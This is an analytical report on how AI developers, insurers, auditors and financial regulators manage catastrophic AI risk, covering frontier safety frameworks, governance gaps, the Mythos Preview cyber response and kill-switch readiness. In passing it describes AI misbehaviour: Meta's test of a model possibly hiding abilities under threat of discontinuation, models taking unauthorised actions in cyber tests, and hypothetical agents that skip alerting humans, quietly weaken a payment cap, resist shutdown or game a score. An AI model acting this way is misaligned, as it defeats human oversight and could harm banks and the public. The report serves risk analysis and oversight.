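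Insurers could bring extreme risk into a company's budget through the premiums they charge. The imaginary $2 billion company preferred accuracy tests to hard limits on its agents because the tests left it $200,000 a year better off. If its insurer cut the premium by $250,000 for companies with hard limits, the limits would become the better deal. The insurer might gain too, since it would pay out less if the same fault hit many of its clients at once. It is one of the few private companies with a financial reason to care about what happens at all 200 banks using the same agent.

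An insurer that excludes AI losses has no reason to offer the discount. The exclusion leaves the company to bear its own losses, which may make it more careful, but only about losses it could survive. Even an insurer that offers cover sets a maximum payout, so the premium on a $50 million policy reflects only the first $50 million of losses from a disaster.

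## How do companies that build frontier models divide the work?

Companies that build frontier models usually cover catastrophic risk in their frontier safety frameworks and leave other AI risks to the general responsible AI program. They differ more over who is in charge. At Microsoft, the executives who run the general program also have the final say on frontier models. At Meta, one of the people overseeing releases is the chief AI officer, whose job is also to build better models. The evidence is directly about catastrophic risk, but most of it comes from the companies' own policies and reports.

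### What the frontier frameworks cover

The research organisation METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and a developer piloted the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In May 2024, Microsoft and 15 other AI companies promised governments that they would use such frameworks to manage extreme risks.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers five capabilities of AI models: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, helping with serious cyberattacks, doing expert work autonomously, escaping human control, and manipulating people on a large scale. Risks that don't threaten national security or public safety at scale go to the company's general responsible AI program. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), that program gives special review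 to uses of AI that could affect someone's legal status or opportunities, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* address severe risks and complement a broader program. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in three areas.

| Company | Extreme risks in the framework | Who acts on a dangerous test result | What it tells outsiders |
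|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, loss of control, manipulation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Promises to publish each model's risk rating and relevant tests |
| Google | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, misalignment | An internal governance function | In 2025, aimed to alert governments to some dangerous models |
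| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Head of model development, chief security officer and legal counsel receive the result | Test results for some models |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk, with legal, policy, risk and compliance teams | Safety reports on its most capable models |

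Microsoft ties its general and frontier AI programs together more closely than Amazon does. In its response to the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire, Amazon defined AI risks for its Nova models by citing its frontier framework. Microsoft began its definition with the general program and described frontier risks as ones that need additional steps.

Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, openly excludes radiological and nuclear weapons from its safety framework, as well as AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI. Cohere says it left these risks out because research on how likely they are is still immature. That may be true, but NIST warns that a risk nobody can measure isn't necessarily low. Businesses won't learn from the framework whether Cohere's model could evade its controls.

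Loss of control is also the least developed part of Microsoft's framework. Microsoft added it in February 2026, in an update that followed new rules in the EU, California and New York. For weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, the framework describes what a model at each risk level can do. For loss of control, it says only that Microsoft is researching how to test for the risk and how much of it to accept. Microsoft has assigned responsibility for the risk but has no control for it. Its transparency report adds that the February changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy".

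Google's 2024 framework covered misalignment in a single line. The company now tracks whether a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation to be dangerous if misaligned. Before releasing a model that does, Google DeepMind must judge that the safeguards are good enough, or that the model is very unlikely to be inclined to cause that kind of harm.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test of whether a model would hide its abilities when indirectly threatened with being discontinued. The model refused many more questions, but its accuracy on the ones it answered stayed about the same. Its written reasoning suggested it was refusing for safety reasons, so Meta saw no need to intervene. That conclusion relies partly on the model's own account of its motives, which is weak evidence if the concern is deception.

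### Who is in charge

Microsoft assigns catastrophic risk to its responsible AI program. The executives in charge of AI governance make the final decision on a frontier model, and the chief responsible AI officer reviews changes to the framework. A Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, oversees the program every quarter. This arrangement brings extreme risks to the attention of very senior people, though they are also responsible for running the business.

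In 2025, Meta brought its AI work together in Meta Superintelligence Labs and made Alexandr Wang, the former head of a data-labelling company, its first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). The chief AI officer knows the models well and can act quickly, but a delay would also hurt the officer's own projects. A bank would normally have someone outside the business line challenge a decision about whether to delay. Meta involves its legal, risk and compliance teams, but doesn't say in its report whether they can overrule the chief AI officer.

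G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has the clearest example of a joint board. Its Frontier AI Governance Board brings together the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without the group, and OpenAI's board can reverse their decision.

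Whoever decides also needs a standard for what is safe enough. Google DeepMind may consider whether rivals already offer similarly capable models with few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

### How a Microsoft model gets from testing to a customer

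Microsoft's framework begins with a screening test. Staff measure a frontier model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, during training and again before release. They use only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. This would rule out a mathematics competition on which MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model described by Microsoft AI (2026), can score 97%.

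The screening is based on the assumption that a model has to be generally capable before it can be dangerous. Screening this way saves effort, and the assumption is probably right for most weapons work. The screening is less suited to misalignment, because two equally capable models may differ greatly in how willing they are to deceive people. Microsoft intends to replace the general tests with more direct ones as the science improves.

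A model with frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment. Testers try to bring out its full abilities, for example by retraining it or connecting it to tools, and rate each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. A model is rated "medium" if it gives an expert some help with a known CBRN weapon, and "high" if it gives meaningful help to someone with only a general scientific education.

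Microsoft can release a low- or medium-risk model under the ordinary rules of its responsible AI program. A high- or critical-risk model needs further safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and a new test must then show that the risk has fallen to medium or lower. Staff must also argue that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and executives then approve or reject the release. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment.

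The specialists therefore hand a model over to the general program when it is rated "medium." A medium-risk model can still give an expert some help with a weapon, so the general program and any customer who buys the model take on a small part of the catastrophic risk.

In June 2026, Microsoft offered MAI-Thinking-1 to selected business customers in a private preview. Microsoft's teams had identified harmful content, risks from AI agents and misuse for cyberattacks as the main concerns. Customers received Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, which contains much less than was promised in the framework.

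| What the framework promises customers | What the June 2026 card contains |
|---|---|
| Summary of test results | A reference to the technical paper |
| Deeper assessment of dangerous capabilities | Nothing |
| Safety and security measures | One sentence on design principles and a reference to the technical paper |
| Prohibited uses | "The provider has not supplied this information" |

The last entry is odd, because the provider is Microsoft itself. The card also gives no rating for any of the five dangerous capabilities, so a customer can't tell from it whether the model needed the deeper assessment. It does cover pricing, data licensing and how much text the model can handle. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* also promises "enterprise-grade security and compliance". Purchasing departments usually ask about these things.

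The gaps in the card are partly excusable. A private preview is an early test with a few customers, the technical paper covers safety evaluations, and Microsoft may have filled the gaps before the public preview in August. But a compliance officer at the hypothetical bank would probably file the card and never open the technical paper. If the card gave the five ratings before and after safeguards, she could copy them into the risk register.

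Meta publishes much more about its model's dangers. It reports that it could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology before it added safeguards, and that the model with safeguards refused 95.4% of one set of hazardous biology questions. Deloitte was one of the outside firms that helped with this part of the work, but its August announcement of AI assurance services for ordinary clients didn't mention mass harm.

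Even so, the bank would learn little about its payments agent from Meta's report. Meta assessed Muse Spark Contemplating as a chatbot without tools that users could direct, and ruled out some routes to loss of control partly for that reason. The bank's agent can move money, so the bank would need to ask its supplier whether anyone had tested the model with similar tools and permissions.

Published results also go out of date. Amazon has released safety tests of several Nova models, but by July 2026 it was scaling back part of that range, including Nova Premier, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). Customers need new results whenever they change models.

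### How SaferAI rated 12 companies

SaferAI compared the frameworks of 12 developers, including all the companies discussed above, with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, for a framework that didn't mention the subject, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Six other companies that had promised a framework, including Mistral AI, had not published one.

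The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% at Cohere to 49% at Anthropic.

Most companies explained fairly well how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. They scored much lower for assigning someone to check or challenge that decision. None had an established central risk function, a team that coordinates all of a company's work on AI risk. NVIDIA came closest, scoring 50% because its risk management teams have the authority to intervene. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, at 50%, because its framework makes frontier work subject to the company's independent auditors.

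A large bank would normally have all three. A company that combined the best governance commitments in the 12 frameworks would score 75%, so most of what individual companies lack already exists elsewhere in the industry.

The scores call for some caution. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates only the text of the frameworks, so a company gets no credit for excellent auditors if its framework doesn't mention them. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores predate the 2026 revisions by Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Google has since added a section on governance, but an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

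### What internal auditors could check

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, so they can tell directors what managers would prefer to leave out. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that internal auditors examine catastrophic risk at three levels. They could check whether tests of a model's dangerous capabilities are sound, whether the systems around the model would detect misuse or theft, and whether the people responsible for release decisions follow the company's own rules.

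Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it is expensive, and the results are soon out of date because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Auditing the company's decisions is cheaper, and the results stay useful for longer. For example, an auditor could list every release in the past year that safety staff wanted to delay, and find out who overruled them and why. That doesn't require much knowledge of machine learning, and it would address the gap that SaferAI found.

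Developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss about three releases before its results came out. Gomez and colleagues therefore also discuss quarterly, rapid and continuous audits, though more frequent audits would take up more of the safety teams' time.

Auditors learn most from a model's internal test results, logs and code, but each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. A company could combine an in-house chief auditor with outside specialists and give each person only the access they need.

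Internal auditors who report to the directors can't do much if the directors don't want to hear bad news. A clean audit, like a clean assurance report, may show only that a company followed a weak policy. For example, Microsoft's auditors could confirm that the company is researching loss of control, as the framework says, without finding out whether anyone could stop one of its models.

### What happened to earlier responsible AI teams

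In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules. That November, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to teams working on generative AI.

Moving specialists into product teams can help because they will know what those teams are planning, and the interviews with ethics staff showed how much depends on that knowledge. But the specialists then also report to managers with launch dates, and there may be nobody left to compare problems across products.

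Microsoft has since built a large program, with responsible AI "champions" in its product groups. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. Meta's replacement is closer to its model builders. According to Meta, its earlier framework referred difficult findings to unspecified senior decision-makers, but its 2026 report names the posts.

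Teams that work on extreme risks can be reorganised too. OpenAI created its superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and dissolved it in May 2024. A separate team has its own budget and leaders, but being separate also makes it easy to close.

### When separation helps

The case for separate specialists is strongest when the risk involves weapons. Judging whether a model's advice on viruses is dangerous takes expertise that very few people have and that privacy lawyers lack. Meta's specialists found a risk in chemistry and biology that the company had to reduce before release. A general review focused on individual rights and opportunities could easily have missed it.

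The danger is that everyone else stops thinking about the subject. Google may be an example. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, reviewed public statements up to November 2025 and found that the leaders of Google DeepMind regularly discuss such risks in interviews, while those of its parent company don't. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the biggest risk could be missing out. This is only evidence about what leaders say in public, but staff notice what their chief executive talks about.

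Microsoft has tried to avoid this by writing the requirements for frontier models into its general Responsible AI Standard. Even so, the work can divide in practice, as it did in the general program's review of Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and manage calendars. Microsoft's list of the main risks includes people tricking the agent, instructions hidden in the material it reads, harmful content, and inaccuracy, but not loss of control.

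The team that built Cowork tested whether the agent keeps to its task. Cowork also has to ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission, and it can't access data that the user can't. These limits would also restrain a disobedient agent, as long as the software around it enforces them. The general program may therefore be reducing the risk of losing control of AI, although the work isn't labeled that way.

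Separating frontier specialists from general reviewers looks riskier for loss of control than for weapons, because the danger depends heavily on what an agent is allowed to do. Microsoft's frontier specialists test models but have no agreed thresholds for this risk. Its general reviewers see the finished agents but don't list the risk by name. More than 30% of the sensitive uses the general reviewers examined in the year to June 2026, at least 135 cases, involved agents or similar autonomy. It would be useful to know how many of those cases they referred to the frontier specialists.

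## Do AI agents and AI-enabled cyberattacks bring these concerns back?

AI agents and AI-enabled cyberattacks have brought some of the concern about catastrophic risk back into ordinary companies, where security teams mostly handle it. In 2026, banks and their regulators responded to the danger of AI-enabled attacks within weeks, and by the autumn regulators were also looking at whether banks can control their own agents. They have paid much less attention to an agent's goals or to who controls the most powerful models. The regulators' warnings are directly relevant to catastrophic risk because they cover harm to the whole financial system. The evidence about companies' own controls mostly concerns ordinary security incidents, so it applies to catastrophic risk by analogy.

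### Why security teams can take these risks on

A large company's security team already has most of what catastrophic-risk concerns usually lack, including a chief information security officer (CISO) who owns the risk, a budget, and a plan for whom to call and what to disconnect during an attack. TechTarget argues that cyberattacks and misuse get attention sooner than job losses or concentration of power because they are easier to identify and assign to somebody. It also reports that in many organisations security teams are taking over AI governance, while broader responsible AI work has no clear owner or has lost priority. Most of the people it quotes work for technology vendors, but the interviews with ethics staff are consistent with its account.

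The financial incentives are also different. The hypothetical $2 billion company had little reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster because other people would bear 98% of the loss. A cyberattack that stops its factories for a week hurts the company first, so it will pay for a good part of the defence even if it ignores the harm to the public.

AI agents fit into corporate security work because security staff can treat an agent much like an employee's account. They decide which systems it can enter, log what it does and cancel its access if it behaves oddly. They can do this before anyone knows why it misbehaved, which is useful if the reason might be misalignment.

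An AI agent that moves money against instructions would fit fairly naturally beside rogue employees among the operational risks that banks must hold capital against. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), regulators have in recent years made banks hold some capital against such risks, which also include cyberattacks and lawsuits. Banks have sometimes objected because these risks are harder to measure than a bad loan, but regulators required the capital anyway.

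This authority is mainly for emergencies, such as disconnecting a system during an attack. The interview studies contain no example of a security team stopping a product launch.

### How banks and regulators responded to Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos Preview, an AI model developed by Anthropic. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The company had at first given access only to a small group of technology and finance companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure important systems before similar models became available. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign of concern about the whole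 financial system.

A software flaw is most dangerous after attackers can exploit it and before a company fixes it. If a bank needs 30 days to install a fix and attackers need 25 days to work out how to use the flaw, the bank is exposed for five days. If an AI model cuts the attackers' work to one day, the bank is exposed for 29 days. And if the model finds hundreds of flaws at once, the same staff have to fix all of them.

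In May, the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, said in a joint statement that frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could do in cybersecurity, at greater speed and lower cost. They wanted boards to understand the risk, and firms to fix flaws faster, watch their suppliers' software, consider insurance and prepare to recover from attacks. The statement ends with a note that it is not meant to introduce new expectations. The authorities evidently thought that their existing rules already covered the danger, and firms could absorb the advice easily because it meant doing more of the work they already knew.

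In the same month, the European Central Bank told eurozone banks to speed up their fixes, while US regulators had set no formal expectations (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings* describes banks in the United States, Europe and Japan reviewing old systems and repairing them sooner. In July, the ESRB, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system, found limited but consistent evidence that frontier AI models with cyber capabilities can discover large numbers of flaws, many of them serious (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026).

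By the end of August, the concern had reached G20 finance ministers. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. The FSB (2026) calls cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier models. Bailey asked governments to prioritize the safe release of models, and asked financial firms to ensure they and their main technology suppliers can recover from an attack.

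He also told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). This resembles the payments clerk's fear of the same fault occurring at many banks, though here an attacker or a failed supplier is the more likely cause.

Martin adds that the letter followed cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute in which models took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems. Those actions are much closer to loss of control than to ordinary hacking. But the advice to banks is about resilience, and a bank's defences work the same way whether the attack comes from a criminal or from a model acting without authorisation. The developer is left to find out why the model did it.

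Regulators have since looked more closely at the agents that banks run themselves. In October, *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that US and European banking regulators were examining AI agents and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption. The Dubai regulator's discussion paper, *Frontier and agentic AI* (DFSA, 2026), says that what an agent could do to financial services depends on its access and the controls around it, as well as the model's capability. A bank can decide the access and controls for itself. However, the paper creates no duties.

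Banks also depend on suppliers to fix flaws in the software they buy. In *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, Clancy (2026) reports calls made in December for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

### What EY told risk executives

EY gave less advice on cyber-capable models than the regulators did. *How can AI build resilience*, which EY published in June 2026, describes two shocks facing risk executives: the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and frontier models' ability to find software flaws at massive scale. It then states that it "offers no advice on responses to either crisis". EY's reason is that the next shock will be different, so companies should get better at handling shocks in general. That is a fair point, but a bank with hundreds of unfixed software flaws also needs help responding to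 the current threat.

EY's general remedy is for risk departments to use much more AI. Software would simulate thousands of scenarios, including unlikely disasters, and agents would watch for early signs of them. One European carmaker has tested a system of about 15 such agents, which warned that closing the strait could cut the company's helium supply. EY's examples are about geopolitics and supply chains, but a company could use the same method to explore catastrophic AI risk if it included that risk in its scenarios.

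For the study, EY surveyed 1,200 risk professionals at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The survey ran in April and May 2025, about a year before Mythos Preview, so it can't show how executives reacted to that model. Of those surveyed, 45% ranked the low priority of risk work among the top three barriers to adopting new technology in their risk departments. In separate interviews, risk leaders often said they were in "wait-and-see" mode, waiting for proof that AI was worth adopting widely. The study doesn't record them as waiting to see whether AI was dangerous.

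EY also advises companies to consider replacing human approval of each action ("human in the loop") with supervision, where people step in when an agent crosses a set threshold ("human on the loop"). It argues that people stop paying attention when they have to check every detail. This is plausible, since a clerk who approves 500 payments a day will soon stop reading them. But supervision is only as safe as the mechanism that alerts the human. In one EY leader's example, a model does vast amounts of work and then asks a person to choose between two good options. If a misaligned agent decides when to ask, it could choose not to. A threshold built into the payment system, like the hourly cap, would avoid this.

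### How quickly companies could stop an AI system

EY lists "kill switches" among the controls that agents need, but a switch is useful only if staff can find and reach it in time. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology about this.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
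| Time needed to halt an AI system in a security incident | 32% within an hour; 7% more than an hour; 56% don't know |
| Ability to investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators | 43% completely or fairly confident |
| Who would be ultimately responsible | 28% board or executives; 18% chief information or technology officer; 13% CISO; 20% don't know |
| Human oversight of AI actions | 36% approve most beforehand; 26% review some afterwards; 11% step in only when alerted; 20% don't know |

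The 56% is alarming but ambiguous, because a privacy specialist who doesn't know how fast the company could halt an AI system may have a colleague who does. Of the 39% who gave a time, about four in five said within an hour. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process. This is more worrying, because people can't follow a process in an emergency if they don't know it exists.

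Even halting an agent "within an hour" may be too slow. In the hypothetical case of 200 banks running the same faulty agent, an hour was long enough to lose $4 billion. The poll was also about halting a system because of a security incident, which is easier than halting a system that tries to avoid being halted.

Accountability was less settled than the case for security teams would suggest. Only 13% expected the CISO to be ultimately responsible, and a fifth did not know who would be. The person who disconnects a system need not be the person who answers for the damage, but a company should know beforehand who both are.

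ISACA has a commercial interest in these findings, as it released its European results alongside a new qualification in AI risk, according to Compare the Cloud's *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk credential as oversight lags AI adoption*. It surveyed 681 people for those results in February 2026, before the bank chiefs' meeting in Washington, so companies may have improved since. In McKinsey's survey a few weeks earlier, most organisations weren't actively mitigating unintended actions by AI systems either.

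### A catastrophic-risk standard that is still being written

The Cloud Security Alliance has made the most direct attempt to bring catastrophic risk into corporate security. In April 2026, its new non-profit foundation launched the Catastrophic Risk Annex (Cloud Security Alliance, *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*, 2026). The annex will extend the Alliance's existing AI Controls Matrix to cover large-scale and irreversible harm.

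The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) describes how experts start from a catalogue of disaster scenarios and write controls for them, such as limits on how far an agent can act alone and which tools it can use. They then decide what evidence an auditor should see. An auditor might check whether an agent can bypass human approval, or whether the kill switch still works under pressure.

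None of this is in force yet. The project started in June 2026, and an expert group is still writing the controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*. Pilot audits are due in 2027 and the finished annex in December 2027. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) promoted the project again in August, it promised pilot audits "with real organizations" but did not name any.

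Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk as participants in STAR for AI, the Alliance's wider assurance programme. All four sell technology, and they signed up to the existing programme, so their participation doesn't show whether there is demand for the annex.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, provided the founding money through a grant for independent research on the gravest risks of AI. The annex may therefore show that a donor can get a subject into a professional standard before clients want it, but it doesn't show that ordinary companies were asking for such controls. The standard's spread will depend partly on whether companies that use AI but don't develop it volunteer for the pilots.

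### The same words in research and in companies

Many of the same terms appear in research on extreme risk and in advice for companies, often with different meanings. For instance, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched the annex, it promised to help companies "say yes to agentic AI without losing control of it", where "control" means ordinary governance of the agents that a company adopts.

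| Term | Example from research | Example from guidance for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | An agent closes complaints unanswered to improve its score | EY wants AI to reassess a company's risk appetite "in alignment with strategic goals" |
| AI safety | Working out whether safeguards would hold against a model that is trying to evade them | EY recommends infrastructure that lets AI "operate safely and at scale" |
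| Red teaming | Experts try to get a model to help design a weapon | Cloud Security Alliance lists red-team results with logs and incident drills as evidence for an audit |
| Loss of control | A model copies itself to other computers and nobody can shut it down | Cloud Security Alliance offers a way to adopt agents "without losing control" |

The gap is widest for "alignment", which a director could take to mean fit with the company's strategy. "Red teaming" causes less confusion. Security teams used the term before AI researchers borrowed it, and both groups mean a deliberate attempt to make something fail. The main difference is that security teams may be looking for a way into the company's data, while AI researchers may be looking for a dangerous ability in the model.

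The communities don't always keep to their own meanings either. On the day of the launch, the Alliance also described catastrophic risk as "loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behavior", which a researcher would accept. A risk register can avoid the confusion by describing the event, such as "agent keeps running after staff order it to stop".

### What survives as a security control

The four-outcome test gives different results for different parts of the original concern.

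| Part of the concern | What security teams and financial regulators make of it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI to break into companies | Faster fixes and recovery plans, owned by the security team | Translated |
| One fault or attack hits many companies at once | Recovery plans at each firm; warnings from regulators | Partly translated, partly passed on |
| An agent exceeds its authority and staff can't stop it | Access limits, approval rules and a kill switch | Translated if the limits sit outside the agent and staff test them; otherwise diluted |
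| An agent has aims of its own and hides them | Logs and monitoring for odd behaviour | Mostly dropped |
| Competition leads companies to cut corners on safety | A reason to adopt AI sooner | Dropped |
| AI gives a few people or companies too much power | Dependence on a few suppliers | Diluted |

"Translated" in the top row needs a qualification. Faster fixes protect the company that makes them and, at a large bank, everyone who relies on its payments. But like PepsiCo's firewalls, they do nothing about harm elsewhere, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon.

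The best argument for leaving misalignment to security teams is that limits on access work whatever the agent's aims, but it fails when the agent can do serious harm within its permissions. If the hypothetical bank followed the British advice to consider automated fixes and gave a second agent permission to change the payment system's code, that agent could weaken the hourly cap on payments while repairing something else. The access log would show only authorised changes. The British authorities do tell firms to manage the operational risks of faster repairs, but a reviewer who expects only honest mistakes will check the code less suspiciously than one who also looks for sabotage.

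EY suggests "guardrail agents" that would watch other agents, but these have a related weakness. If a guard and the agent it watches run on the same model, both may have the same fault. A bank could run the guard on a different supplier's model and plant violations to see whether the guard reports them.

Researchers worry that a race will make AI developers and users careless, but EY uses the race as a reason to hurry, warning companies that wait for a crisis that "the game will be over before it's started". The main example of restraint in 2026 came from outside the companies that buy AI. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the company had agreed to hold back a public release while officials worked out what to do.

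The concern about power has narrowed to a question about suppliers. In a Reuters report on Bailey's letter, Seers writes that Bailey thought the financial sector's dependence on a few powerful technology providers could undermine confidence in the whole system. A bank can contract with a second provider in case the first one fails, but this doesn't change how much influence the two providers have together. The careful release of Mythos Preview had a similar side effect. It gave some of the world's largest companies a head start in finding their own flaws, and Digital Watch reports that smaller banks have been relying on what the larger ones choose to share.
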